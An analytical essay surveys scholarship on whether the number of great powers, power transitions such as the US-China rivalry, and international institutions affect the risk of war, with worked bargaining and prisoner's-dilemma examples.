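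It also explains why the two weaker powers tend to unite. Suppose three states have nine, six and three units of power, and the winners divide a defeated state's power in proportion to their own. If the weakest joins the strongest, it ends up with 4.5 units and its partner with 13.5. If it joins the middle state, it ends up with six and its partner with twelve, so it has half its partner's strength instead of a third. The article applies this to China and Russia, predicting that they will stay together against the United States.

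The evidence comes from three periods: the kingdoms that succeeded Alexander the Great's empire in the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC, China's Three Kingdoms in the third century AD, and China again in the sixth. These cases have little in common apart from having three great powers, so any pattern they share is interesting. But because every case has three powers, they cannot by themselves show that two or five would have fought less. The argument also depends on Russia being a pole today, which is doubtful.

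### Is one power safer still?

Waltz and Deutsch and Singer wrote during the Cold War and said little about a world with one pole. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), Wohlforth argued that great powers fight mainly because they compete for leadership or cannot tell who would win, and that America's lead after 1991 was large enough to remove both reasons. In his view, no state could hope to defeat the United States, and weaker major powers had less reason to fear each other because the United States could intervene.

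Monteiro replied in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that the argument for unipolar peace covers only wars among great powers. Under unipolarity, a small state that defies the strongest power has no other great power to protect it, so it has to give in or arm itself, and arming may provoke an attack. If the strongest power withdraws instead, small states are more likely to fight each other. By Monteiro's count, the United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War (59 per cent), while great powers were at war in 16 per cent of their years under bipolarity and 18 per cent under multipolarity.

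The comparison is a bit unfair, because with one great power a single country's foreign policy determines the whole percentage, while under multipolarity the peaceful years of several countries bring the average down. But Monteiro is right that Serbia and Iraq gained little from the peace Wohlforth described. Still, Wohlforth's case is more relevant to whether the world should fear the end of American dominance, because a war between great powers could kill far more people than the wars Monteiro counted.

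### What the statistical studies found

Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published one of the first large tests in 1972. They compared how concentrated power was among the major powers between 1820 and 1965 with the amount of war that followed, measured in nation-months (one country at war for one month). In the nineteenth century, more war followed when power was concentrated, but in the twentieth, more followed when it was spread out, so the study gave some support to each side of the debate.

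In *International Subsystems* (1970), Michael Haas studied regional systems in Europe, Asia and pre-unification Hawaii and concluded that bipolar systems have fewer but longer wars. Jack Levy found nearly the opposite in *The Polarity of the System and International Stability* (1985), which covered the great powers since 1495. In his study, bipolar periods had more frequent but less serious wars than multipolar ones.

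Wayman showed that part of the confusion comes from the word *bipolar*, which can mean that two states are much stronger than the rest or that alliances have hardened into two hostile camps. These are different things, and one can exist without the other:

| | Loose alignments | Two hostile camps |
|---|---|---|
| **Power spread among several states** | Europe after the First World War | Europe in the Second World War |
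| **Power concentrated in two states** | Europe by the early 1970s, in part | Europe in the early 1950s |

Waltz mostly praised the concentration of power in two states, while Deutsch and Singer mostly criticised hostile camps. Wayman concluded that both views could be right and tested this on the major powers from 1815 to 1965, using data from about every five years.

For power, he checked whether the two strongest states had more than half of the major powers' combined capabilities, which they did about two-thirds of the time. Wars were no rarer in those years, since only 27 per cent of them occurred in the other third of the period. But three-quarters of the wars that began when power was more spread out were large, while three-quarters of those that began when two states held most of it were small.

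He measured alliances by counting each group of major powers bound by defence pacts as one pole, adding the powers outside any such group, and dividing the total by the number of major powers. If three of five powers form a bloc, the bloc and the two other powers make three poles, for a score of 0.6. A low score means that the major powers are grouped into a few blocs. Over the whole period, this score had almost no correlation with the concentration of power (0.01), so the number of strong states was almost no guide to whether they had formed blocs.

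In the twentieth century, war tended to decrease after alliances loosened and increase after they hardened. The correlation between changes in the alliance score and changes in the amount of war was −0.56, so alliances could account for about 31 per cent of the variation. In the nineteenth century, war tended instead to follow the loosening of blocs. Wayman's explanation, which he could not test, is that governments that sensed a war coming left their blocs to keep their options open.

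These correlations do not prove that alliances cause wars, since governments also form alliances when they expect to fight. But Wayman's distinction matters for Guterres's fear of a Great Fracture, because Waltz's case for two strong states does not show that two closed camps would be safe. On Wayman's evidence, the safest combination in the modern era was two strong states with loose alignments around them. A country like India, which works with the United States on some matters and with Russia on others, may therefore make today's world safer even if it never becomes a pole.

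Bueno de Mesquita's study of the twentieth century found the opposite about alliances. More war followed when there were more separate clusters of states (a correlation of 0.32) and when their number had been rising (0.52). But he counted clusters among all countries, including very small ones. For 1960 he treated Finland and Mongolia as an eleventh cluster, which raised the number of possible pairs of clusters from 45 to 55, as much as NATO did. Wayman reasonably doubted that the two countries had much influence on whether the great powers fought. He also compared nine measures of alliance blocs and found that some were unrelated and others moved in opposite directions.

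Studies of longer periods suggest that war is less likely when there are fewer great powers. William Thompson's *Polarity, the Long Cycle, and Global Power Warfare* (1986) covers the 490 years from 1494 to 1983. Wars between global powers were least likely in years when one power was dominant or nearly so, slightly more likely with two powers, and much more likely with several. When Thompson divided the years into shorter periods, though, bipolarity was sometimes as dangerous as multipolarity.

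More recent work has reached similar conclusions. *A comparative test of theories of polarity and conflict* (2009), a doctoral thesis from the University of Alabama, applied the same test to several scholars' definitions of polarity. It also controlled for "Kantian" influences, which usually means democracy, trade and shared membership of international organisations. It found unipolarity to be the most peaceful and multipolarity the least. *The Magnitude of Warfare Revisited* used five measures of polarity for 1816 to 1992 and found initial support for the idea that wars last longer on average when there are more poles.

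Ted Hopf (1991) makes the most useful sceptical case because he studied a period in which the number of great powers changed. Europe went from several great powers to two between 1495 and 1559, and it was just as unstable afterwards. Hopf thinks the balance between attack and defence explains this instability better than the number of powers does. He includes in that balance how easily a conqueror could turn captured land into more power, and what leaders believed about war. Christensen and Snyder reached a similar view about twentieth-century alliances, which suggests that scholars have focused too much on the number of great powers.

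### Why the results differ

One reason is that there are very few cases. Levy notes in *War and Peace* that wars big enough to decide who leads the system have happened at least once or twice a century since 1500. Even two or three a century would make only 10 to 15 cases. Thompson's 490 years can't be counted as 490 separate cases, because a single war, such as the First World War, can span several of them. Wayman's result about large wars also depends heavily on the two world wars, which both began when power was unusually spread out.

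Scholars also disagree about which systems were bipolar. Most historians treat nineteenth-century Europe, with its five great powers, as the classic multipolar system. Yet Wayman classes two-thirds of his 150-year period as bipolar. The Cold War makes up only about 20 of the 150 years, so most of his bipolar years fall before 1945. His definition requires the top two states to be rivals and able to do without allies, but a high share for those two states shows neither. The late 1930s are equally hard to classify. Schweller has described them as a system of three powers (Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States), while *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* counts France and calls the system multipolar. The Second World War can therefore be used as evidence that tripolar systems are prone to war or that multipolar ones are.

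The answer also depends on whether "more war" means more wars or larger ones. Ten wars in which two countries fight for six months each add up to 120 nation-months of fighting, while one war in which five countries fight for four years adds up to 240. The first case has ten times as many wars but half the magnitude. Levy and Wayman both found that bipolar periods had smaller wars but not fewer of them, so counting wars and adding up their size can lead to opposite conclusions from the same history. Great-power wars have also become rarer and more severe over the centuries, and researchers could mistake this trend for an effect of polarity.

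The historical record offers fair evidence that wars among several powers of similar strength tend to be larger, but little evidence that such powers fight more often. Guterres is probably concerned with the size of wars, since his example is 1914 and not the many small wars of the nineteenth century.

The hardest problem is separating the effect of having two great powers from the effect of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union became the two dominant powers in 1945, the year of the first atomic bombs, and modern history has no long period with two such powers and no nuclear weapons. Deutsch and Singer said in a footnote that their argument left out radical changes in weapons. By 1988 Waltz himself found it hard to believe that bipolarity alone had kept the peace. He thought some of the Cold War's crises would have led to war in earlier times, and he put the chance of a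 major war between nuclear states close to zero.

If Waltz is right about this, his earlier argument matters much less. Several great powers with secure nuclear weapons might be about as safe as two, and the world wars would be a poor guide to the future. But *Nuclear Technology, Multipolarity, and International Stability* (1966) describes how arms-control theorists in the 1960s generally thought that each additional independent nuclear power made the system less stable, even though traditional theory held that several powers were safer than two.

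One reason to worry is that two states can both be content with equal arsenals, but with three, a cautious government may want enough weapons to match both rivals combined in case they join forces. No two of the three can both do this unless the third has no weapons. If A, B and C are the sizes of the three arsenals, and A = B + C and B = A + C, then C must be zero.

Waltz argued that states do not need to match each other's arsenals. Once a state has enough weapons to survive an attack and strike back, adding more does not make it safer and should not frighten others. The logic is convincing, but both superpowers kept building weapons they did not need. Waltz admitted that the explanation had to lie in domestic factors, which his theory did not cover.

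## Is the shift from one leading power to another dangerous in itself?

Guterres's image of purgatory implies that the danger lies in the passage from one order to the next, however many great powers each has. Scholars use the term *power transition* for a period in which a rising state approaches or overtakes the leading one. The Greek historian Thucydides wrote that the rise of Athens, and Sparta's fear of it, made the Peloponnesian War inevitable.

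Chinese officials like to invoke the "Thucydides Trap", as de Guzman (2026) notes in *Xi Warns Trump of 'Thucydides' Trap'*. In Beijing in May 2026, Xi Jinping asked Trump whether their countries could overcome it, according to CNA's *Xi's 'Thucydides' Trap' warning during summit with Trump revives debate*. In Washington that September, Xi said that they could. In *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*, Wang (2026) considers this perhaps the most important sentence of the visit. Scholars are less sure that the trap exists.

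### When is war most likely?

The American political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory in 1958. He argued that the strongest state builds an international order whose rules benefit itself and its allies. While the leading state is far ahead, a state that dislikes those rules cannot hope to overturn them by force. In his theory, war becomes likely when a rising state is dissatisfied with the order and nearly as strong as the leader. Balance-of-power theorists think instead that rivals of equal strength hold back because neither can count on winning, and that the danger comes when one state grows too strong.

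Robert Gilpin reached a conclusion close to Organski's in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). States grow at different speeds, but the division of territory, influence and prestige among them changes much more slowly. Gilpin thought this mismatch tends to widen until a major war settles who leads.

Organski's followers usually treat two states as equals once the rising state has 80 per cent of the leading state's power. They have never agreed on when war breaks out during a transition, as Levy points out in *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020). Organski thought the rising state attacks before it overtakes the leader. In *The War Ledger* (1980), he and Jacek Kugler studied more cases and concluded that it attacks afterwards. By 2000, others in the same school were reporting that the risk of war is highest before the overtaking.

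A rising power has little reason to attack early, because it would probably lose and could simply wait. Organski himself called such an attack foolish. The leading power has a better reason to strike early, because its advantage is shrinking. Some of Organski's followers reply that a preventive war would break the leader's own rules and alienate its allies. Levy doubts that this would matter much, because those allies also stand to lose if a new power writes the rules.

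Dissatisfaction is even harder to measure than power. Researchers have tried comparing states' alliances and the interest rates at which they borrow, but have not agreed on a measure, and most tests leave dissatisfaction out. This gap is serious because Organski and Kugler held that satisfied powers do not fight.

### Why don't the two sides make a deal?

War destroys lives and wealth on both sides, so there should be some agreement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why the two sides fail to reach it, a question most theories of war don't address.

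Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and war would cost each of them 10. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each side, so any split that gives each of them between 40 and 60 beats fighting. More generally, call the first state's chance of winning p and the two sides' costs c₁ and c₂, as shares of the prize. The splits that both prefer to war give the first state a share between:

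p − c₁ and p + c₂

This is the *bargaining range*, and its width is the sum of the two costs. In this simple model, parity neither causes nor prevents war. If the first state's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the range moves from 40–60 to 70–90 but stays 20 wide.

If the existing split lies outside the range, one state will demand more. For example, a state that has 30 and could expect 70 from a war will do so. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls a state dissatisfied if it prefers fighting to the status quo, which gives Organski's vague term an exact meaning. But dissatisfaction should not lead to war here either, because the other state would do better to concede 70 and keep 30 than to fight and be left with 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10.

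Fearon found two main reasons why such deals fail. One is that governments know things about their own strength that they cannot safely reveal. In 1903 Japan offered Russia several compromises over Korea and Manchuria. Russia refused them, largely because its leaders did not believe Japan would dare to attack. Japan attacked in 1904 and won. The Japanese had known how much their army had improved and had far better intelligence about Russian forces, but they could not prove this beforehand without giving away their plans.

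Power transitions probably make this problem worse, because reputations for strength go out of date. Fearon suggests that a rising state may even fight to show that it is stronger than others realise.

His other reason is the *commitment problem*, which is that a state cannot bind itself to keep a promise it will later have reason to break. This can cause a war even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is.

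### How a shift in power can rule out a deal

Suppose now that the dispute covers two periods and the prize is worth 100 in each. Each side loses 20 by fighting a war, whoever wins, and a war in the first period settles the dispute for both periods. The rising state has a 0.3 chance of winning a war in the first period and a 0.7 chance in the second.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120. If it waits, a war in the second period will be worth only 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10 to it, so the rising state need offer it only 10 then. Even if the rising state gives up the whole prize in the first period, the declining state gets only 110 from peace. So it attacks, although the war wastes 40 that the two could have shared.

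| | Declining state | Rising state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War now | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| Peace without a guarantee | at most 110 | at least 90 | 200 |
| Peace with 30 guaranteed in the second period | up to 130 | at least 70 | 200 |

The rising state would gladly promise the declining state 30 in the second period, because keeping 70 is much better than the 40 it can expect from war. But once it is stronger, it can go back to offering 10, and both sides know this in advance. A credible guarantee of anything over 20, from an institution or another source, would restore peace.

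In this account, the declining state attacks because it dislikes the peace it will have to accept, not because it expects a later invasion. It does not have to think the rising state is unusually greedy or hostile, since any state in that position would be tempted to ask for more.

The result depends on which state makes the offer in the second period. If the declining state does, it can keep 50, because a war in that period is worth only 50 to the riser. Peace is then worth up to 150 to the declining state, so it does not attack.

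The size and speed of the shift also matter. If the riser's chance of winning rose from 0.3 to only 0.5, the declining state could count on 30 in the second period. Peace could then give it up to 130 in total, enough to keep it from attacking. In this example, war becomes unavoidable only if the riser's chance more than doubles. Powell shows that large, rapid shifts also cause two other kinds of war that Fearon discusses: pre-emptive attacks, where striking first brings a big advantage, and fights over things that would make their owner stronger, such as the Golan Heights. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state builds superintelligent AI, which could shift power much faster than economic growth does.

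The prospect of a very destructive war can keep the peace even without a guarantee. If war did more than 40 in damage to each side in the example, the declining state would rather take the whole prize now and get nothing later than fight. Nuclear weapons make the damage from war far greater than the value of almost any prize, so transitions between nuclear powers may be much safer than earlier ones. A longer future makes peace harder to keep. With ten periods instead of two, war would have to do more than 600 in damage before the declining state preferred peace, because it would face nine later periods of bad bargains instead of one.

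Germany's fear of Russia before 1914 is Fearon's main historical example. A stronger Russia might never have attacked Germany or Austria-Hungary, but it could have pushed harder in the Balkans and threatened Austria-Hungary's stability. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon does not think this problem caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but it did make them more willing to risk war.

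A rising power can also give away some of its new strength. In eighteenth-century Europe, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. Fearon interprets this custom as a way of removing the rivals' reason to attack.

### Allison's sixteen cases

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, made the Thucydides Trap famous with his book *Destined for War* (2017). The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, on which the book relies, lists 16 cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war. The four exceptions are the challenges by Spain to Portugal in the 1490s, by the United States to Britain around 1900, by the Soviet Union to the United States, and by Germany to Britain and France since the 1990s.

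Allison's team drew the cases from standard histories and used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle disagreements among historians, according to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*. The team counts a rivalry as a war if the fighting killed at least 1,000 people in a year. It says it looked for every case since 1500 rather than a sample, so the usual worries about sampling bias do not arise. It admits that there is no agreed measure of national power. A standard dataset lists 95 wars between states since 1816, and only six meet the team's criteria, so most wars fall outside the trap even if Allison is right about it.

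The Portuguese case shows how a guarantee can help an agreement last. Columbus's voyages suddenly made Spain a rival to Portugal's overseas empire, and in 1494 the two crowns agreed in the Treaty of Tordesillas to divide the new lands between them. The deal held even after it became clear that Spain had received much the better part of the Americas. Neither side could easily afford a war, but the Belfer Center gives more weight to the pope, who could damage a Catholic monarch's legitimacy by excommunicating him. No authority has comparable power over the United States and China.

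Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, objects that Allison never defines his terms, so it is unclear whether a state counts as rising if it closes a fifth of the gap with the leader in ten years, or in fifty. Allison counts Germany's growing influence over its own allies in NATO and the European Union as a transition, but not America's replacement of France as the main outside power in Indochina.

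The choice of cases affects the result a good deal. Allison's website lists 14 more candidates, seven of which ended in war. Including them would change the count from 12 wars in 16 cases to 19 in 30. If each case had an even chance of ending in war, 12 or more wars in 16 cases would happen about 4 per cent of the time, and 19 or more in 30 about 10 per cent. Luck could therefore more easily explain the result for all 30 cases than the result for the original 16, which looks like a real pattern. Of the seven cases since the middle of the twentieth century, one led to war.

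Students and faculty at NYU repeated the study and also complained that it leaves "rising" and "ruling" vague. They thought it would be better to explain the quality of relations between two states than war alone. Their version has 21 cases, but they left three out of their calculation because these were mainly dynastic or religious quarrels.

Hanania also argues that Allison chose states that were already rivals, so the share of his cases that ended in war is a poor guide to how often rising and leading powers in general will fight. If China had grown rich without challenging the American position in East Asia, it would not have counted as a case. Allison says he included every case, but that does not solve the problem, because his definition excludes states that rose without a quarrel.

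Another problem is that some of Allison's cases cover long periods. He counts the rivalry between the Habsburgs and the Ottoman Empire, with wars from 1526 to 1699, as one case. Great powers fought often in those centuries, and many neighbours would have had at least one war in 170 years even if neither had been rising. To find out whether a rise makes war more likely, Allison would need to compare his cases with pairs of great powers whose relative strength was stable, but he doesn't include any such pairs.

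Levy criticises Allison's reading of the most important case, the First World War. Allison presents it as a struggle between Britain and a rising Germany, but their naval race was basically over by 1911–12, and Germany was more worried about Russia. This may help the general argument, because Germany was then the declining side facing a rising neighbour, as in Fearon's model. But it also shows how easily a historian can find a power transition in the background of a big war.

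Allison answers some of these objections in an appendix to the book. He agrees that 16 cases are too few to support laws or regularities, and says he wanted to explore a phenomenon, not create a dataset for statisticians. Hanania points out that Allison also wrote in *The Atlantic* that, judging by the historical record, war between the United States and China is more likely than not. *War with China Contrasting Visions* notes how often he reminds readers that 12 of the 16 cases ended in war. He can reasonably use the cases to show that such rivalries are dangerous, but if he also uses them to estimate the probability of war, he has to accept statistical scrutiny of them.

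### Two transitions without a war

The American economy overtook Britain's between 1875 and 1880, according to the estimate Organski's followers use. They say there was no war because the United States was satisfied with the order Britain had built. The two countries had similar institutions, America stayed out of European politics, and British investors made money in America. Chan considers this peaceful transition evidence against Organski's theory. Levy disagrees, because the theory predicts war only when the rising power is dissatisfied.

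Levy is right about the logic, but it is easy to call a state satisfied once you know that it did not fight. Britain and the United States had a very tense relationship during the American Civil War and quarrelled over Venezuela's border in 1895–96. By then, as Chan notes, Germany was a greater threat to Britain than the United States was. A simpler explanation for the peace is that Britain could give way in the Americas without much harm and needed its strength closer to home. Theories that look at only two states at a time leave out the effect of a third, in this case Germany.

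The Soviet Union never came near 80 per cent of American GDP, so by the usual measure the Cold War was not a power transition. Its end is a harder case for Fearon's theory. The Soviet Union weakened quickly in the late 1980s, which gave it a reason to fight, or at least to hold on to Eastern Europe by force, before its position got worse. Instead, it let the communist governments there fall in 1989 and accepted a united Germany in NATO.

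Nuclear weapons probably explain much of this. They made war ruinous and meant that a weaker Soviet Union did not have to fear invasion. In the example above, it could count on keeping much more than 20 in the second period. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, also wanted to reform the country and spend less on the military, goals that a model of two rational states leaves out.

The commitment problem did appear later. Russian leaders say Western officials assured Moscow in 1990 that NATO would not expand eastwards. American officials have denied that this was a promise, and no treaty ruled out expansion. NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999, when Russia was too weak to prevent it.

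Britain gave way to a rising state, and the Soviet Union gave way to a state that was already ahead, but both could accept decline because it did not threaten their survival. Austria-Hungary in 1914 had much less reason to believe it could survive decline.

### What the statistical studies found

Organski and Kugler claimed that wars between the leading powers happen only during transitions. Levy says this is wrong, because Chan identifies many great-power wars that happened without a transition. Transitions could still make war more likely, just as drunk driving makes accidents more likely even though many sober drivers crash.

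Efird's *From war to integration* reports that tests covering the last two centuries support power transition theory when they consider changes in relative power together with hierarchy and whether both states are satisfied. It adds that these conditions leave leaders room to choose between war and peace.

But these tests rest on few large wars, some of which may not belong in the sample. Organski and Kugler included the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71 and the Russo-Japanese War, but Levy and Chan point out that no country fighting in either was trying to replace Britain as the leading power. Even in the two world wars, Germany mainly wanted to dominate Europe. Levy thinks balance-of-power theory is a better starting point for explaining both.

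Gill-Tiney's 2023 thesis, *Rising Powers, Subordinate Monopolization, and Major Interstate War*, examines the disputes of 13 rising powers between 1816 and 2010 to explain why some rising powers fight and others do not. War with another major power was more likely when the rising power tried to close weaker countries to everyone else's trade and military interests, and much less likely when it left them open. Japan's rise, for example, led to war with Russia because Japan wanted Korea to itself, although Japan was no threat to the Russian heartland thousands of kilometres away.

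Gill-Tiney found more consistent support for this explanation than for ones based on relative power, status or domestic politics. The sample of thirteen rising powers is small, but the finding is more useful to governments than most in this field because a rising state has much more control over how it treats its neighbours than over its growth.

Studies of this kind are unlikely to predict individual wars. *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that if uncertainty is needed to explain war, the conditions scholars blame for war must also exist between states that stay at peace. If governments could tell in advance which disputes would end in war, they would adjust their offers and avoid fighting.

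### Do the United States and China fit the theory?

The most dangerous years could lie ahead or already be over, again depending partly on the choice of measure. China's economy has not reached the 80 per cent mark at market exchange rates, but it passed it years ago at purchasing power parity. Its military spending is still far below it.

It is also unclear how dissatisfied China is. In the book that DiCicco and colleagues discuss, Chan argues that China has mostly accepted the existing order and that the United States has done more to change it. He wants Washington to make room for China, including by reducing its support for Taiwan, and worries that leaders who expect a dangerous transition will help cause one. In *China and Thucydides's Trap*, Chan (2020) thinks the theory is more a misguided way of framing the debate about China than a serious attempt to explain war.

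Tadeusz Kugler, one of the reviewers, replies that China has built the world's second-largest navy, opened bases abroad, seized land and sea in the South China Sea and fought Indian soldiers on a disputed border. Chan seems right that China has benefited from open trade and has little reason to wreck it, but Kugler is right that China wants to change who controls what in Asia. Levy asks whether the two countries are competing for their region or for the whole world. Organski's theory is about the whole world, but a war over Taiwan could happen even if China had no ambitions outside Asia.

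Some people think China's rise is already over. Its economy was about three-quarters the size of America's in 2021, at market exchange rates, and that share has fallen since. McKinney (2017) reports in *Straw Men and the Thucydides Trap* that Arthur Waldron, an American scholar of China, criticized Allison's book in a review for ignoring China's economic and social troubles. McKinney thought the review was superficial, which was also Waldron's criticism of the book.

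A peak in China's power would not necessarily make war less likely. In *Danger Zone* (2022), Beckley and the historian Hal Brands argued that a country that has stopped rising is especially dangerous, because it may try to take what it wants before it weakens. Their argument is the two-period example with China as the declining state.

The evidence that China's power has peaked is mixed. Part of the fall in its GDP relative to that of the United States comes from exchange rates, and its military spending is still growing. The outcome of a war over Taiwan would depend on the forces each side could bring to the area, where China has the advantage of being close, and not on the size of the two economies. Chinese leaders might therefore expect their chances to improve even while their economy falls further behind. The worst case would be one in which both governments expected their chances to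 get worse, because each would then have a reason to act early.

Taiwan is also unusually hard to bargain over. Controlling the island would improve China's access to the Pacific, and Taiwan makes most of the world's leading AI chips. Conceding it would therefore make China stronger in the next dispute, and China could not easily commit to making no further demands. Powell's analysis suggests peace is hardest to keep in disputes of this kind.

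Nuclear weapons make a deliberate American attack to stop China's rise very unlikely. A more plausible danger is that one side makes a limited move, such as a blockade, and misjudges the other's response. On the first day of the Beijing summit, Xi said that he and Trump had agreed to build a relationship of "constructive strategic stability" over the next three years and beyond, CNA reported. Allison called it a step in the right direction that was easy to say and hard to do. Such a declaration will reassure the weaker side only if the stronger one would lose something by abandoning it.

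## How could institutions keep rivals at peace, and do they?

An institution can make breaking a promise worse for the United States or China, but it cannot force either to keep one. In *The demand for international regimes*, Robert Keohane (1982) set out to explain why so many states cooperate year after year under agreed rules, which is puzzling if, as realists hold, conflict between states is the rule. He argued that even selfish governments want rules and regular meetings because these make agreements easier to reach and check.

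### What can an institution do without a police force?

Governments that know little about a rival tend to plan for the worst, which feeds the security dilemma. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, argue that better information lets a government prepare for what is likely rather than for the worst. In 1975, for example, the United States, the Soviet Union and most of Europe agreed to announce large military manoeuvres in advance, so that nobody would mistake an exercise for an invasion.

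Information helps only if governments are willing to act on it. *International Institutions* (Keohane 1998) cites UN inspectors' access to Iraq as an example of the practical questions that institutions raise. Inspectors returned in late 2002 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but the United States still invaded in March 2003. Searches after the invasion found no stockpiles either.

*Monitoring* lets states check whether others are keeping a particular promise, and game theory can put a value on it. Suppose two states have agreed to limit their missiles, and in each round each can keep the agreement or cheat. If both keep it, each gets 3 points. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*. In a single round, each state does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 point when they could have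 had 3.

Repetition can change this, because the victim can refuse to cooperate later. How much this deters a cheater depends on its *discount factor*, δ, which is how much it values a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. With a δ of 0.9, a payoff of 100 next year is worth 90 today. Suppose the victim notices the cheating after k rounds and never cooperates again. The cheater then gets 5 in each of the first k rounds and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 throughout. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if:

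3 ≥ 5(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏ, which simplifies to δᵏ ≥ 0.5

If cheating comes to light after one round, δ has to be at least 0.50. The minimum rises to 0.71 if detection takes two rounds and 0.84 if it takes four. Someone has to catch the cheater before the discounted value of future gains falls below half. A government that values next year at 80 per cent of this year will keep the agreement if inspectors would catch it within three years, but not if they would need four. Faster inspection can therefore save an agreement that would otherwise collapse, even if neither government becomes more trustworthy.

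The calculation assumes that the victim never forgives. If the victim resumed cooperating after two rounds of retaliation, δ would have to be at least 0.62 even with a delay of only one round.

Ronald Mitchell, whose research Keohane and Martin cite, found that states' compliance with rules on oil pollution at sea depended on the kind of rule. Rules about the tanks that ships may use greatly reduced deliberate oil discharges, probably because inspectors can check a tank in port, while hardly anyone can watch a ship empty its tanks at sea. Negotiators can therefore strengthen an agreement by choosing limits that are easy to check, which will matter for AI too.

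A cheater may also lose the trust of states it did not cheat. Institutions make this damage to its *reputation* more likely because they keep a public record of who promised what. If a bad reputation reduces what the cheater gets from its dealings with others by 1 per round, the cheater gets 0 instead of 1 once the victim notices. The δ needed for a four-round delay then drops only modestly, from 0.84 to 0.80. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, and other governments went on signing agreements with it.

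*Issue linkage* similarly gives governments more to lose if they cheat, because it ties a promise on one subject to benefits on another. It also lets them trade favours. During the Falklands War of 1982, Britain made concessions on the budget and farm policy of the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, to get the other members to keep up their sanctions on Argentina.

Mearsheimer (1994) thinks in *The False Promise of International Institutions* that this case shows little, because the deal was easy and Britain could have made it without the Community. Keohane and Martin reply that the sanctions caused public protests in some countries, and that most countries outside the Community were slower to help. Japan refused at first, and the United States waited until war had broken out. Keohane and Martin are probably right that the Community made a difference, but it helped friendly countries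 act together against an outsider, which is much easier than keeping peace between rivals.

Even states that trust each other may fail to agree because they want different deals. In the bargaining model, any split that gives each side between 40 and 60 is better than war, but each side would rather have 60 than 40, so both may hold out until the talks fail. A court, a mediator or an existing rule can make one split stand out as the obvious choice. Keohane and Martin call such a split a *constructed focal point* and cite research which found that the European Court of Justice provided such points for EU members.

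The last mechanism is *restraint by the strong*. When one state is much stronger than the rest, the others may fear that it will dominate or abandon them. John Ikenberry, an American political scientist, argues that a state fresh from winning a great war can calm these fears by accepting rules that bind it. It gives up some freedom while it is strong, and in return the others accept an order that will still serve it when it is weaker. His main example is the United States after 1945. Ruggie (1995) adds that American policymakers had institutional aims in mind in dealing with the UN, NATO and European unification, and that realists opposed them each time.

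This kind of restraint could also ease the commitment problem. In the earlier two-period example, the declining state needed a promise of just over 20 in the second period. A rising state that broke this promise would gain about 10, because it could take 90 instead of 80. To deter this, membership of an institution would have to be worth more than 10 to the rising state, and the other members would have to be willing to expel it. Access to trade might well be worth that much. But a state strong enough to break its promise may also be strong enough to stop the others from punishing it.

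### Do institutions only reflect power?

Mearsheimer argues that the strongest states create institutions to keep or increase their power, so the institutions have little influence of their own. He accepts that NATO helped prevent a third world war, but he sees it as an American tool for managing the Soviet threat. In his view, the balance of power between the two superpowers kept the peace.

His most important argument is about *relative gains*. In the prisoner's dilemma, each state cares only about its own payoff. But a government that fears its rival may turn down a deal that gives it 3 and the rival 6, because the rival could spend the difference on weapons. If a state counts each unit its rival gains as a loss of half a unit to itself, δᵏ has to be at least 0.78 instead of 0.50 for cooperation to last. If it counts each unit as a loss of a whole unit, mutual cooperation is worth no more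 than mutual cheating, and no amount of monitoring can sustain the agreement.

The political scientist Charles Lipson pointed out another problem with military agreements, which is that a state that cheats might win so quickly and decisively that the victim has no later round in which to retaliate. If there is a one-in-four chance that the cheater will be too strong to punish by the time anyone notices, δᵏ has to be at least 0.67 for the agreement to hold. If the chance is one in two, even a very patient government will cheat.

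| Rounds before anyone notices | δ needed in the basic case | If a rival's gain counts as half a loss | With a one-in-four chance of a decisive win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Realists are therefore right that rivals find agreements about weapons especially hard to keep. But detecting cheating faster helps in every column, and would probably also reduce the cheater's chance of a decisive win.

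Realists have some evidence that relative gains matter even between friendly countries. Stephen Krasner studied negotiations over international communications and found that governments cared a great deal about who would gain more and hardly at all about cheating. Michael Mastanduno found that concern about relative gains also affected American policy towards Japan, an ally, on fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television.

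Keohane and Martin accept that relative gains can matter, but they think how much depends on the number of major states and whether attack is easier than defence. With several major states, one that falls behind a rival can look for partners among the others. Mearsheimer answers that real multipolar systems have usually had only five or six great powers, often very unequal ones. If the world now has two leading powers, it is close to the worst case for institutions in this respect. Nuclear weapons should make relative gains matter less, but the superpowers competed intensely for advantage in the Cold War even when both had huge arsenals.

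Rivals can still cooperate. *Which synthesis?* examines Austria and Prussia, arch-rivals in the second half of the eighteenth century that cooperated in some cases and failed to in others. Cooperation between rivals can also harm other states. In 1772, Austria and Prussia joined Russia in taking large parts of Poland.

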